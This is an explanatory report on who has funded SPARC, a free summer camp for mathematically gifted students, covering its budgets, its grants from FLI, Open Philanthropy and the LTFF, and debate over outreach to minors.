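# Who has paid for SPARC, the free summer programme for mathematically gifted high school students

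## What SPARC is and how its first years were paid for, 2012–2015

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free residential camp in California for about 30 high school students who are exceptionally good at mathematics. Many have scored highly in national or international competitions. The camp has run every year since 2012, at first for eight days and since then for between ten days and two weeks. In the slides *SPARC*, Christiano (2017) described 12 days with 30 hours of class on mathematics and computer science, decision-making and "being a human", and the outside world. The founders thought that young people who are very good at mathematics seldom apply that skill to their own lives or to large public problems, and that they could start doing so years earlier than they usually do.

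*AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) lists five founders: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. In the early years, Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang were doctoral students at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT respectively. Critch and Salamon were co-founders of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Most of the teaching was unpaid. Chen, who had spent two summers at SPARC as a student and one as a counsellor, told prospective applicants in *Things SPARC* that tuition, room and board were free. In 2015 SPARC paid for students' flights according to financial need, so families who could afford the ticket bought it themselves.

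Students attend SPARC for free, and most of the donors covered here come from two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The other is the rationality community, the network around CFAR and the website LessWrong that studies how to reason and decide better.

### How a grant reaches the camp

SPARC was not a registered charity in these years, so it needed one to take in its money. CFAR did this as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives and holds funds for a project that has no charitable status of its own. On its page *Sponsored Projects*, the Center for Applied Rationality lists SPARC among the projects it sponsors in this way. (The arrangement has since changed. Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, shows a separate charity with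 its own tax filing for 2024.)

In its early years, SPARC's budget was part of CFAR's. The organisers did not plan a separate account for the camp until 2016, which would still be within the same charity. Before then, a gift to CFAR could end up paying for SPARC even if nobody had earmarked it for the camp.

The large grants that came later involved more steps. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided the money. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that Good Ventures created with the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked into the project and recommended the grant. CFAR then received the money as a designated grant, meaning one paid for a single named purpose, and SPARC spent it.

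This path makes it easy to count the same grant twice. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* lists the May 2016 grant that ended the improvised funding described below as $304,000 over two years. Good Ventures' entry of the same title lists the same amount, month and two instalments. Adding the two entries together would give $608,000 for a single $304,000 grant. Both entries also name CFAR as the recipient, so only the stated purpose distinguishes SPARC's money from grants CFAR received for its own work.

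### Looking for money, 2012 to early 2015

SPARC had institutional backers before it had a regular funder. In the spring of 2012, several staff members of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, were developing the camp with Christiano, a research associate there. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its old reports now carry the new name. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) describes the camp as a step towards finding "elite young math talent" that might be useful in the institute's own research.

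The only cost figure for that first summer is a forecast of roughly $30,000. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, gave it in a LessWrong post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), part of a series on ways to "purchase AI risk reduction". He added that the camp would have no classes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), though he expected it to draw young talent towards efficient altruism. One commenter doubted that a new camp would do better than established ones such as Ross and PROMYS, which had experienced teachers and much better funding, and thought SPARC would need a lot more money to attract top students. The organisers' side replied that those camps taught other things and "don't put these young students into contact with us". The organisers had already filled their places by writing directly to the students they wanted.

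The camp took place at UC Berkeley that August. According to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute co-sponsored it with CFAR, which was then still separating from the institute. They are the only early sponsors named in a first-hand source, and neither published the amount it gave. Both had close ties to the camp, as the institute had helped design it and two of the camp's founders were at CFAR.

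SPARC still had no permanent funding for its second year. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch asked readers with ideas for funding the camp itself to contact him, Christiano or Steinhardt. The camp went ahead that August and grew to nearly two weeks. CFAR's appeal for its annual fundraiser that December, *Why CFAR?* (2013), listed free programmes such as SPARC among the uses for donations. CFAR's paid workshops brought in more cash than they cost, but there were too few of them to cover its core operations. Some of CFAR's ordinary donors were therefore probably paying for SPARC in these years, but the amount can't be worked out because CFAR and SPARC shared a budget.

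Critch later appealed publicly for more dependable funding. *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising* is undated, but it refers to a recent open letter by AI researchers that appeared in January 2015, so Critch probably wrote it in the first months of that year. He cited alumni who had joined or started groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity. Fundraising, though, was still "an ad-hoc venture requiring many volunteer person-hours". The same volunteers wrote the lectures and tried most of them out on one another before choosing the best for the camp, and Critch wanted them to have more time for that work. He asked for an introduction to any foundation or individual who might fund the programme.

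### The 2015 budget

The first year with proper accounts is 2015, thanks to a *Statement of Finances* that SPARC prepared when it applied to Open Philanthropy the following year. The camp ran from August 4 to 16 and was the fourth by the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, although Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that SPARC had existed for three years. SPARC spent the money as follows:

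| Item | Cost in 2015, to the nearest dollar | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | $53,014 | 58.3% |
| Pay for CFAR staff | $12,000 | 13.2% |
| Travel | $11,965 | 13.2% |
| Meals and snacks | $10,832 | 11.9% |
| Supplies, printing, a hired car and sundries | $3,131 | 3.4% |
| **Total** | **$90,942** | **100%** |

That is about $3,000 a student if there were 30 students, and roughly three times Muehlhauser's forecast for a shorter camp in 2012. Well over half went on facilities, which were beds and classrooms for the camp and for a three-day workshop where the instructors prepared. Travel includes flights for instructors and for students in need.

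The salary line is small because few people were paid. It covered CFAR staff who taught at the camp, while instructors from elsewhere volunteered. Open Philanthropy checked each of the key people and found that only Salamon was paid for her SPARC work. It understood that even she spent little more time on the camp than the volunteers did, since her main job was running CFAR. Critch and Zhang both had titles at CFAR but worked on SPARC unpaid. The $90,942 therefore understates the camp's cost because it leaves out the instructors' donated time, which nobody priced and which may well have been worth more than some of the cash sponsorships.

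The organisers had expected to spend $79,350 but went over by $11,592.02, about 15 per cent. CFAR covered the difference, although its own finances were weak. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, a write-up of a separate grant, reports that CFAR's 2015 winter fundraiser went relatively poorly and left it with very little in reserve. SPARC had no reserve, so a few more overruns of that size, or the loss of one sponsor in the spring, would have forced it to turn to CFAR for help.

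It is still unclear who the other sponsors were. SPARC wrote that "a number of sponsoring organizations" had funded the 2015 camp, but the public copy of its statement omits the details for confidentiality. Some of the sponsors, in 2015 or earlier, were companies. Steinhardt led the search for corporate funding, and Open Philanthropy described the amount SPARC had received from companies as limited. SPARC estimated that companies would give in the low tens of thousands of dollars a year in future. Neither organisation named a company. Trading firms sponsor the camp today, but that is not evidence that they did so in 2015.

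### The Future of Life Institute's grant

The only outside grant of this period whose amount is public came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals and chose 37 of nearly 300 applications. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $88,050 for the "Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition", with Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, as the primary investigator.

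SPARC was an odd fit for a research programme, and FLI put it under conferences and education with three other projects. For one of these, FLI recommended $111,757 to CFAR, in Salamon's name, to teach specialised rationality skills to AI researchers. That money is not part of SPARC's total, although Salamon was one of SPARC's founders and CFAR held SPARC's money. Christiano also won a grant in the same round, for his own research on keeping AI systems under human control.

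FLI spread the $88,050 over three years, or $29,350 a year. SPARC reported exactly that amount as FLI's contribution to the 2016 camp, and Open Philanthropy expected a similar amount in 2017. It is less certain which year the remaining instalment paid for. The 2015 camp was expected to cost $79,350, exactly $50,000 more than one FLI instalment. This strongly suggests that the budget combined FLI's money with $50,000 from other sources, though it could be a coincidence. FLI also planned for most of its projects to start by September 2015, and the camp was over by mid-August, so the money may have arrived after SPARC had paid for the camp.

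The grant provided $29,350 a year, just under a third of what the 2015 camp had cost. This was an improvement on asking around for money every spring, but SPARC still had to find about $60,000 a year.

Going by the proposal, FLI was paying for a supply of careful AI researchers. The project summary, which Kumar reproduces, begins with the claim that AI is more likely to turn out well if the people who build it are thoughtful and safety-conscious. It then proposes a summer programme for extraordinarily gifted students, with an emphasis on AI, on correcting cognitive biases and on choosing a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many of the classes would be about AI and related technical subjects, and two would deal specifically with AI's effects on society.

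This is quite different from the camp of 2012, which deliberately had no classes on existential risk. It also goes further than the organisers' descriptions of SPARC elsewhere. Zhang told Kumar that the instructors talk about effective altruism a great deal but "don't push the students to become EA", and Kumar reports the same restraint about careers in AI. Christiano's slide of topics has no separate heading for AI. Some of the difference is surely due to the audience, since an applicant to an AI safety fund will write about AI safety. But the camp did hold more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017, including Steinhardt's on machine learning and one by Christiano called "Irresponsible Futurism".

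Kumar's page also lists a machine-learning paper by Steinhardt and Percy Liang as a publication under the grant. Part of the $88,050 might therefore have gone to Steinhardt's own research, but this seems unlikely for 2016, when SPARC was counting on a full third of the grant for the camp.

Two donors funded FLI's programme. Musk's gift supplied up to $6 million for this round. Open Philanthropy followed the applications closely, decided that good proposals would go unfunded at that level, and added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy therefore contributed to the fund that paid SPARC a year before it recommended a grant to SPARC directly.

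It is unclear whether any of Open Philanthropy's money reached SPARC. Musk required FLI to pay out his donation evenly over three years, and Open Philanthropy's contribution made it easier to fund shorter projects. SPARC's grant was paid in three equal instalments, so it would have met Musk's condition without Open Philanthropy's money. In a later review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, but it did not identify them. Dividing every grant in proportion to the two donations would put Open Philanthropy's share of SPARC's $88,050 at about $14,500. This is only a rough guide, and adding it to Open Philanthropy's own grants to SPARC while also counting FLI's grant in full would count the same money twice.

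The three-year grant was also less secure than it sounds. Because of how FLI was itself funded, it issued multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and some recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan and hire. SPARC had nobody working for it full time, and an instalment of $29,350 was not enough to hire someone who would.

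## The first Open Philanthropy grant, 2016

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant that gave SPARC the money for a hire. It was for $304,000, with $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017. Open Philanthropy later made three more grants to the camp, but explained only this one at length. Nick Beckstead, its programme officer for scientific research, had talked to SPARC's staff about the camp, its finances and its plans, and they read the write-up before it went online. The grant was one of a small number that Open Philanthropy expected to make that year to organisations in the effective altruism community, so it saw SPARC as both a maths camp and part of that community.

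### What the money was for

The grant's main purpose was to pay half the salary and benefits of a new logistics manager, with CFAR paying the other half from its general budget. It also covered events for former students, travel reimbursement, unexpected costs and some of the other expenses of hiring the manager.

The manager's post cost $95,000 a year, according to the write-up of a larger grant that Open Philanthropy made to CFAR later in 2016. In May Open Philanthropy had described a "full-time logistics manager", but CFAR now expected the new person to spend half the week on SPARC and half on CFAR's own operations. Each half cost $47,500. The earlier grant covered SPARC's half and the new one covered CFAR's, so Open Philanthropy paid for the whole post.

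Only the half in the May grant counts as funding for SPARC. The CFAR grant also included $120,000 that doesn't count, because it was for EuroSPARC, a pilot camp in Europe modelled on SPARC and later renamed the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR).

SPARC was also due an instalment of its FLI grant in each of the two years. The table compares this known income with the camp's 2015 spending. It excludes company donations, which SPARC hoped to save.

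| | 2015 (spent) | 2016 (expected income) | 2017 (expected income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | – | $137,000 | $167,000 |
| FLI | – | $29,350 | about $29,350 |
| **Total** | **$90,942** | **$166,350** | **about $196,350** |
| Half of the logistics post | – | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Left for everything else | $90,942 | $118,850 | about $148,850 |

SPARC's known income for 2016 was more than 80 per cent above its 2015 spending. Most of the increase went on the manager's pay, which left the camp with about $28,000 more than it had spent in 2015, and it could expect about $58,000 more in 2017. The $28,000 estimate may be too low, because a manager who started after May would not have drawn a full year's pay.

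Open Philanthropy was now providing more than four-fifths of SPARC's known income, though SPARC still expected to raise money from companies.

Open Philanthropy expected its grant to let SPARC save company donations as a reserve instead of spending them. If these donations came to the low tens of thousands of dollars a year, as SPARC expected, one year's worth would probably cover another overspend like the one in 2015.

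Steinhardt told Open Philanthropy that without the grant SPARC could not pay its half of the post. He would also have to spend more time looking for corporate sponsors to cover the other costs, and might not raise enough. SPARC's 2015 accounts make this believable, even though an applicant has an incentive to say it. Open Philanthropy funded only two years because it understood that a third would make little difference to SPARC's plans.

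### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy's main argument was that a stronger camp could interest more of the most mathematically gifted young people in the US in effective altruism, and through it in causes that Open Philanthropy was likely to support. It specifically mentioned risks from advanced AI. SPARC's students were unusually talented, and Open Philanthropy thought very highly of several instructors, some of whom were strongly interested in effective altruism. It also argued that the volunteers would have more time for other work if somebody else ran the logistics.

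The claim about talent is the best supported, given the students' competition results. But those results only show that SPARC chose its students well. Teenagers with such results were likely to do well with or without a two-week camp, so their later success alone doesn't show that SPARC helped them.

Open Philanthropy judged the instructors on its own impressions and on conversations with contacts who knew the camp. The write-up mentions no visit to a class and no survey of former students. Impressions and conversations are a reasonable basis for judging whether instructors are able and serious, but a weaker one for judging how their teaching affects students.

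The step from good teaching to more interest in effective altruism is the hardest to test. Open Philanthropy found SPARC's impact difficult to assess because the camp was only a few years old and its students were still at school. It therefore used cautious wording, saying it was interested in the "possibility" that students would become more aware of effective altruism and thought it "reasonable to expect" that a stronger camp could have this effect.

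Four years later there was still little public data on SPARC's effects. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris (2020) reported knowing a decent number of SPARC and ESPR alumni who now worked directly on causes that effective altruists rank highly, but added that causality is always hard to establish. In the comments, Ryan Carey could think of nobody in the UK or Europe who had come through such programmes and now worked full-time on effective altruism. He asked for American figures, since SPARC had been running for about eight years. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, had attended one of the programmes. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours had seen no data from SPARC and said that such data could change his mind.

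The same year, Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-run future. Open Philanthropy reported in a 2021 call for outreach proposals that several respondents said SPARC and ESPR had helped them. Rose thought that most of the effects in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, around the time of the grant. But Rose invited mainly people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already thought promising, and described the results as primarily "data about success stories". The results show that SPARC helped some people, but not how many of its students went on to this kind of work or how many would have done so anyway.

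Peter Hurford added in the comments on Shlegeris's post that high-achieving school students often want the approval of people in authority, so they may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. An organiser who asked students about effective altruism on the last day of camp could easily overestimate their support for it.

Christiano and Steinhardt were both doing AI research, and Open Philanthropy believed that several of the people handling SPARC's logistics did important work elsewhere. Hiring a manager to take over the logistics would free up those people's time, however the students turned out. Saving their time seems the most dependable reason for the grant, and the one that fits the largest known budget item. It depended on the manager being effective, and Open Philanthropy had doubts about that.

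### CFAR's management and the follow-up questions

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that SPARC's new manager would work for CFAR and report to it. In May it mentioned "some reservations about CFAR's management capabilities". Later that year it said that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", and that it had seen only limited improvement over two years. It nevertheless gave CFAR $1,035,000, of which $720,000 was for organisational improvements.

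It also set out what it would ask SPARC afterwards:

- Who got the job, and how well were they doing it?
- Who managed them, and was that management effective?
- What had SPARC been able to do because of the manager?
- How much time had the manager saved the people who ran the camp?
- What had come of the search for corporate sponsors?

The closest published answer is about CFAR as a whole. When Open Philanthropy renewed its general support for CFAR in 2018, it wrote that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". Those milestones included better accounts, regular reports to supporters and published measures of CFAR's impact. None of them concerned SPARC's logistics, so meeting them does not show whether SPARC had a camp manager or how good that manager was.

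Open Philanthropy also renewed SPARC's own grant in 2018, repeating its hopes from 2016 in almost the same words. It probably would not have done so if the first grant had gone badly. Still, there seems to be no public record of who the manager was, how many hours the volunteers saved or how much companies gave.

Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to encourage more events for alumni and a camp that relied less on its founders. The one known example, a winter SPARC, seems to fit both aims. CFAR told its alumni in an undated update that it had funded this camp, which two former students had organised with help from an instructor. But the camp may have taken place before the grant, and CFAR did not say where the money came from.

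### The objection about influencing minors

Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the grant that it supported SPARC partly in the hope that the high school students who attended would take an interest in effective altruism. Good Ventures published a shorter entry for the same grant, which describes it as support for an organisation within the effective altruism community and mentions that the camp might expand students' horizons. The entry leaves out the hope of interesting students in the movement, so a parent who read only that version would not learn that the funder was especially interested in which ideas students met at the camp.

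The published criticism concerns this kind of outreach in general, not the 2016 grant. Neel Nanda, commenting on Shlegeris's post, found outreach to high school students "more ethically questionable" than outreach to university students, because younger people are more impressionable, especially around adults they respect. Nanda attended ESPR at 17 and had an extremely good experience, but knew others who had pretty negative ones, much more because of the rationality material than because of effective altruism.

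One commenter answered that teenagers will pick up somebody's values anyway, so effective altruists might as well share theirs carefully. Nanda replied that the strength of the influence matters, and that most teenagers never face such a deliberate attempt to shape their views. Nanda's argument is better, because a residential camp has its students all day for up to two weeks, and its instructors are people a gifted young mathematician is likely to admire.

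Another commenter, Matthew van der Merwe, worried about safeguarding. CFAR had let a man who later faced credible accusations of serious abuse assist at ESPR, the European camp. He had invited a student, a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff intervened, and CFAR said it did not believe that any students were harmed. Although this happened at ESPR and not at SPARC, it suggests that Open Philanthropy was right to worry about CFAR's management, and that the risks went beyond logistics.

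Zhang, by then SPARC's director, told Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, that instructors discuss effective altruism without pushing students into it. Zhang called exposing students to good ideas "a healthier way to do mentorship" and said the camp's official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, such as medicine or law. Some of the camp's practices fit this account. In 2017 SPARC made half of its classes optional, and much of the teaching was still mathematics.

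But Zhang was defending Zhang's own programme, on the website of FLI, which had also funded it. Davey also lists a class by Christiano called "Effective Do-Gooding" and guest speakers from several organisations, including Open Philanthropy. Chen, the former student and counsellor, might have provided an independent check. In March 2018 he added a note to his old description of the camp, writing that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015, but he did not explain how.

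Zhang and Open Philanthropy can both be right, because Zhang was describing how the instructors taught and Open Philanthropy was describing why it paid. A funder that wants more effective altruists doesn't need instructors to push anyone if it expects the ideas to persuade some bright students. The absence of pressure answers the worst version of the objection, but it is still unclear whether students and their parents knew what the main donor hoped to achieve when they accepted a free place.

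Open Philanthropy itself later acknowledged the danger. In the 2021 call for proposals, which named SPARC among the programmes it had supported, it described work with young people as "a sensitive area" that could do harm by putting them in environments where they might have bad experiences. It asked for staff who would respect young people's "intellectual autonomy". In the same call, it suggested a new summer school similar to SPARC but with "a more explicitly longtermist focus", meaning more emphasis on improving the long-run future. That suggestion partly supports Zhang, since the funder evidently did not regard SPARC as an all-out recruiting camp.

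On average, people in the 2020 survey thought that 16 would have been the best age to come across effective altruism or related ideas, about four years earlier than they actually had. Open Philanthropy reported that only five wished it had happened later. Three of those five had been 18 or younger at the time, or about 6 per cent of everyone who had started that young. But the respondents were mostly people who had stayed in the movement, and anyone who had left because of a camp was unlikely to be invited.

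## The renewals of 2018 and 2022 and the Long-Term Future Fund's grant

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018 with $560,000 over two years, and again in August 2022 with $700,000 over two years. CFAR received both grants on SPARC's behalf. Together with the 2016 grant, they total $1,564,000.

| Grant | Amount | Average over the two years it was meant for | Time until the next grant to SPARC |
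|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 | $152,000 | 20 months |
| January 2018 | $560,000 | $280,000 | 55 months |
| August 2022 | $700,000 | $350,000 | 24 months |

If the camp still took about 30 students, the 2022 grant alone provided nearly $12,000 per student each year, whereas SPARC spent about $3,000 per student in total in 2015. Some of the new money may have been for activities other than the two-week camp, since Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) gives the 2018 grant's purpose as "SPARC and related activities".

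### What the increase paid for

Neither funder explained why the yearly average rose by 84 per cent in 2018, to $280,000, and there seems to be no public budget for either renewal. Some of the increase probably replaced FLI's three-year grant, which was due to end in 2017. The camp's known income that year was about $196,350, and $280,000 was 43 per cent more than that.

SPARC was also becoming more separate from CFAR. In 2016 CFAR had planned to employ and supervise the camp's logistics manager. In its financial overview for 2018 and 2019, CFAR described SPARC as "independently funded and managed", although it was still legally part of CFAR. A camp that ran itself would have had to pay for work that CFAR's staff had done before. That could account for part of the rise, but CFAR did not say when the change happened or how much it cost.

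The second increase raised the yearly average by 25 per cent. Most of that only kept up with inflation, since US consumer prices rose by about 19 per cent between January 2018 and August 2022.

The available figures for CFAR don't show what SPARC spent. CFAR's overview leaves SPARC out of every figure, along with ESPR and LessWrong, which CFAR also housed. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, a nonprofit newsroom's summary of the charity's tax filings, gives totals for CFAR and everything it housed. For 2018, CFAR put its own income at about $2.2 million, while the tax filing shows $3,858,875. The difference of nearly $1.7 million probably includes SPARC's $560,000, but it must also include money for other projects. The two figures for 2019 are almost the same, which would make sense if CFAR recorded the whole two-year grant in 2018.

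The totals are even less useful for 2022, because SPARC's $700,000 would be about 6 per cent of CFAR's revenue that year even if CFAR recorded all of it at once. CFAR's *Form 990 (2022)* (2024), its tax return for that year, reports revenue of $11,648,954, up from $4,525,208 in 2021.

### Four and a half years on one grant

The yearly averages probably make SPARC look better funded than it was. Open Philanthropy meant the 2018 grant to last two years, but its next grant to the camp came 55 months later. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to CFAR shows none for SPARC in between, and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) describes the new grant as following the 2018 support. The 2018 grant of $560,000 comes to about $122,000 a year over the whole interval, which is less than the 2016 grant's yearly average.

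The money may have lasted because of the pandemic. Facilities, travel and food made up more than four-fifths of the camp's costs in 2015, and SPARC would have saved most of that in any summer when it did not bring students together. It may also have had a reserve by then, since Open Philanthropy had wanted it to save its donations from companies. Without accounts for 2020 and 2021, it is impossible to say how much was left or whether other donors covered a shortfall.

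### Grants to CFAR that were not for SPARC

By 2022 Open Philanthropy had made seven grants to CFAR, worth $4,314,000. Only a little over a third of that was for SPARC.

| Purpose | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $304,000, $560,000 and $700,000 | $1,564,000 |
| Camps in Europe | $120,000 (part of a general grant) and $340,000 | $460,000 |
| CFAR's own work | $915,000 (the rest of that general grant), $1,000,000 and $375,000 | $2,290,000 |

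The $375,000 was an exit grant, a last payment to give CFAR time to find other money. CFAR reported that Open Philanthropy had supported it at about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019 and had then decided to stop. Two years after the exit grant, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to SPARC. It had evidently stopped treating the camp's prospects as tied to those of CFAR, the camp's host, whose management had been Open Philanthropy's main worry in 2016.

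Open Philanthropy gave the European camps at least $970,000, which does not count towards SPARC's total. Of this, $120,000 paid for EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot for roughly 20 students and 10 instructors, and Open Philanthropy expected some of it to pay the instructors for their time. In May 2017 CFAR received $340,000 over two years for the renamed camp, ESPR, which by then took about 40 students aged 16 to 19. After ESPR left CFAR, Open Philanthropy gave it another $510,000 over two years directly. The EA Forum's entry on ESPR counts only this last grant and leaves out the money that went through CFAR.

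CFAR also had other funders. Its overview mentions $150,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund for work on the long-run future, and another $150,000 that the LTFF recommended and an anonymous donor paid. CFAR also planned to ask the Survival and Flourishing Fund to renew a grant of $225,000 a year. All of this was for CFAR's own budget, from which it excluded SPARC. A month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Bob Jacobs published a post on the EA Forum titled "ESPR should return the FTX-funded chateau". The post is about ESPR and is not evidence that FTX paid for SPARC.

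### The change in stated reasons

In 2016, Open Philanthropy named risks from advanced AI among the causes that SPARC's students might take up. Its text on the 2018 renewal does not mention AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was especially interested in "greater awareness of effective altruism and issues important to the effective altruism community".

This is weak evidence of a change of mind. The 2018 text is a single paragraph that refers readers to the 2016 write-up for the reasons behind the grant, so the earlier argument about AI presumably still applied. The vaguer phrase also covers AI risk, which was one of the issues that mattered to effective altruists.

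The 2022 wording differs more. Open Philanthropy now believed that SPARC could encourage students to "work on projects and pursue ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism". Neither earlier text had mentioned longtermism. The 2022 text also omits the hope, expressed in both 2016 and 2018, of expanding the horizons of students with extremely high potential.

Open Philanthropy's stated hope had also shifted from what students would know about to what they would do. A student who heard about effective altruism at SPARC and then became a doctor would have satisfied the earlier hope of greater awareness, but not obviously the hope of 2022. The new wording is therefore harder to reconcile with Zhang's description of SPARC as a camp for future leaders in any field, including medicine, and closer to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which asked for summer schools with a longtermist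 focus. Still, this is a single sentence in a database, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy asked SPARC to change its classes in return for the money.

Open Philanthropy also changed the category it filed its grants under, though we can learn little about SPARC from this. Good Ventures placed the 2018 grant within work to grow "the effective altruism community". The 2022 grant came under "global catastrophic risks capacity building", which means increasing the number and ability of people who deal with threats such as engineered pandemics or dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy later put all seven CFAR grants in this category, including those from 2016. The current list therefore makes it look as if Open Philanthropy had funded SPARC to reduce catastrophic risks from the start. The original texts support that only in part, since the 2016 justification was that SPARC would help effective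 altruism and, through it, reduce AI risk.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's $15,000

Between the two renewals, SPARC received one much smaller grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants totalling $1,650,795, lists $15,000 to SPARC for several unnamed projects during 2021. That was less than 1 per cent of the round's total.

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained that Open Philanthropy had funded SPARC for the previous few years and that SPARC had applied for "a small supplement to that funding", which seemed worthwhile to him. He thought the camp had led some of the world's most promising high school students, including several gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to take an interest in the long-term future and make progress on related problems. He also knew people he considered very competent for whom SPARC seemed to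 have been a critical influence, and he thought it had helped make them competent. He added that SPARC had done well in "surveys of top talent within the EA community" that asked what had got people involved.

His doubts were about the camp's future. The pandemic had harmed SPARC's ability to operate over the past year. He also had "a vague sense" that parts of the programme had got worse, which didn't surprise him because relatively few of the founders were still involved. He had not looked into either concern in depth, and wasn't sure he would find the time for such a small grant.

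The second doubt is more serious. The pandemic was temporary, but Open Philanthropy's original case had rested largely on its high opinion of particular instructors. If many of them had left, Open Philanthropy needed to make that case again for their replacements. The short text on the 2022 renewal does not mention the instructors. Open Philanthropy may well have examined the question privately before committing $700,000, but it published no answer.

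Habryka was more thorough with a larger grant in the same round, $85,000 to a programme called AI Safety Camp. He sent a survey to some past participants and talked to alumni who had gone on to promising work. Another manager, Ozzie Gooen, pointed out in the report that larger organisations take more work to evaluate, and that paying for only a fraction of an organisation doesn't reduce that work. It would have been odd to spend weeks investigating SPARC for a $15,000 grant.

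The grant adds little independent evidence in SPARC's favour. Gooen, writing about a different project that Open Philanthropy already funded, warned that the Long-Term Future Fund would lose most of the benefit of being a second funder if it simply deferred to the first. Habryka did have his own view of SPARC, but he was close to the community around it. He led the team behind LessWrong, which had the same legal home as SPARC, and he judged the camp by people he had met through that community. He was much less likely to meet alumni who had drifted away from it.

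### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Habryka did not name the surveys he meant. They probably included the one Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, since it fits his description and had closed only a few months before the grant. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was meant to inform grants. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, managed the project.

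Open Philanthropy began by asking advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend promising people, favouring those who had come to seem much more promising since mid-2017. Zabel then adjusted the list. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that probably took most of them about three hours. Each could take $200 or have it sent to charity.

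The questionnaire first asked people to think of anything since they became teenagers that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and then to pick the four most important things. After making these choices, they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and places for discussion, and marked how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and the equivalent negative scores for hindrance. It also weighted the answers by its own guess at how much good each respondent's career would do.

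The open questions give better evidence about a camp like SPARC than the lists do, because a person who names SPARC without a prompt has at least remembered it as important, while someone who sees it on a list may only be reporting that they like it. The two methods did not always agree. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation or work among the most important things in their lives, then left it out of their top influences in favour of another.

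There seems to be no public score for SPARC on any of these measures. Rose held back most of the numbers, partly because Open Philanthropy did not want to rank organisations in public. Rose did not include SPARC among the most important influences, such as 80,000 Hours and the university groups, or in the second tier. CFAR is in the second tier, but for its workshops for adults and its help with MIRI's programmes, so its place there isn't evidence about SPARC. Habryka's statement that SPARC did well may be true, but outsiders can't check it against the published results.

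A modest total would not count against the camp. Open Philanthropy did not adjust its results for size or cost, and SPARC, with about 30 students a year, had taught only around 240 by the end of 2019. Most respondents were also too old for the camp when they first encountered effective altruism. Of those who gave an age, 27 per cent, or roughly 50 people, were 18 or younger. SPARC could have introduced only some of those 50 to effective altruism, though it might have helped others who already knew of it.

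The larger difficulty is that the survey had no comparison group. If, say, ten respondents had been to SPARC and said it changed their lives, the camp might have turned ten mathematicians towards problems they would otherwise have ignored, or it might have picked ten teenagers who were already curious about those problems and would have found them at university a year or two later. The survey results would look the same in both cases.

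Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect on them, but few people can say with confidence what they would have done at 20 if they had spent two weeks elsewhere at 16. The respondents also knew that a major funder was asking and could see who had written each answer.

Comparing SPARC with other programmes doesn't solve the problem. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris contrasted SPARC's record with that of SHIC, a programme that had tried to interest high school students in effective charity and seemed to have little success. Shlegeris concluded that outreach should go where promising students are concentrated and engage them for weeks or months. That may be good advice, but SPARC chose its students for exceptional talent, so the contrast mixes the effect of the camp with that of selection. Shlegeris also thought it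 hard to compare SPARC's success rate with that of a university group such as Yale's.

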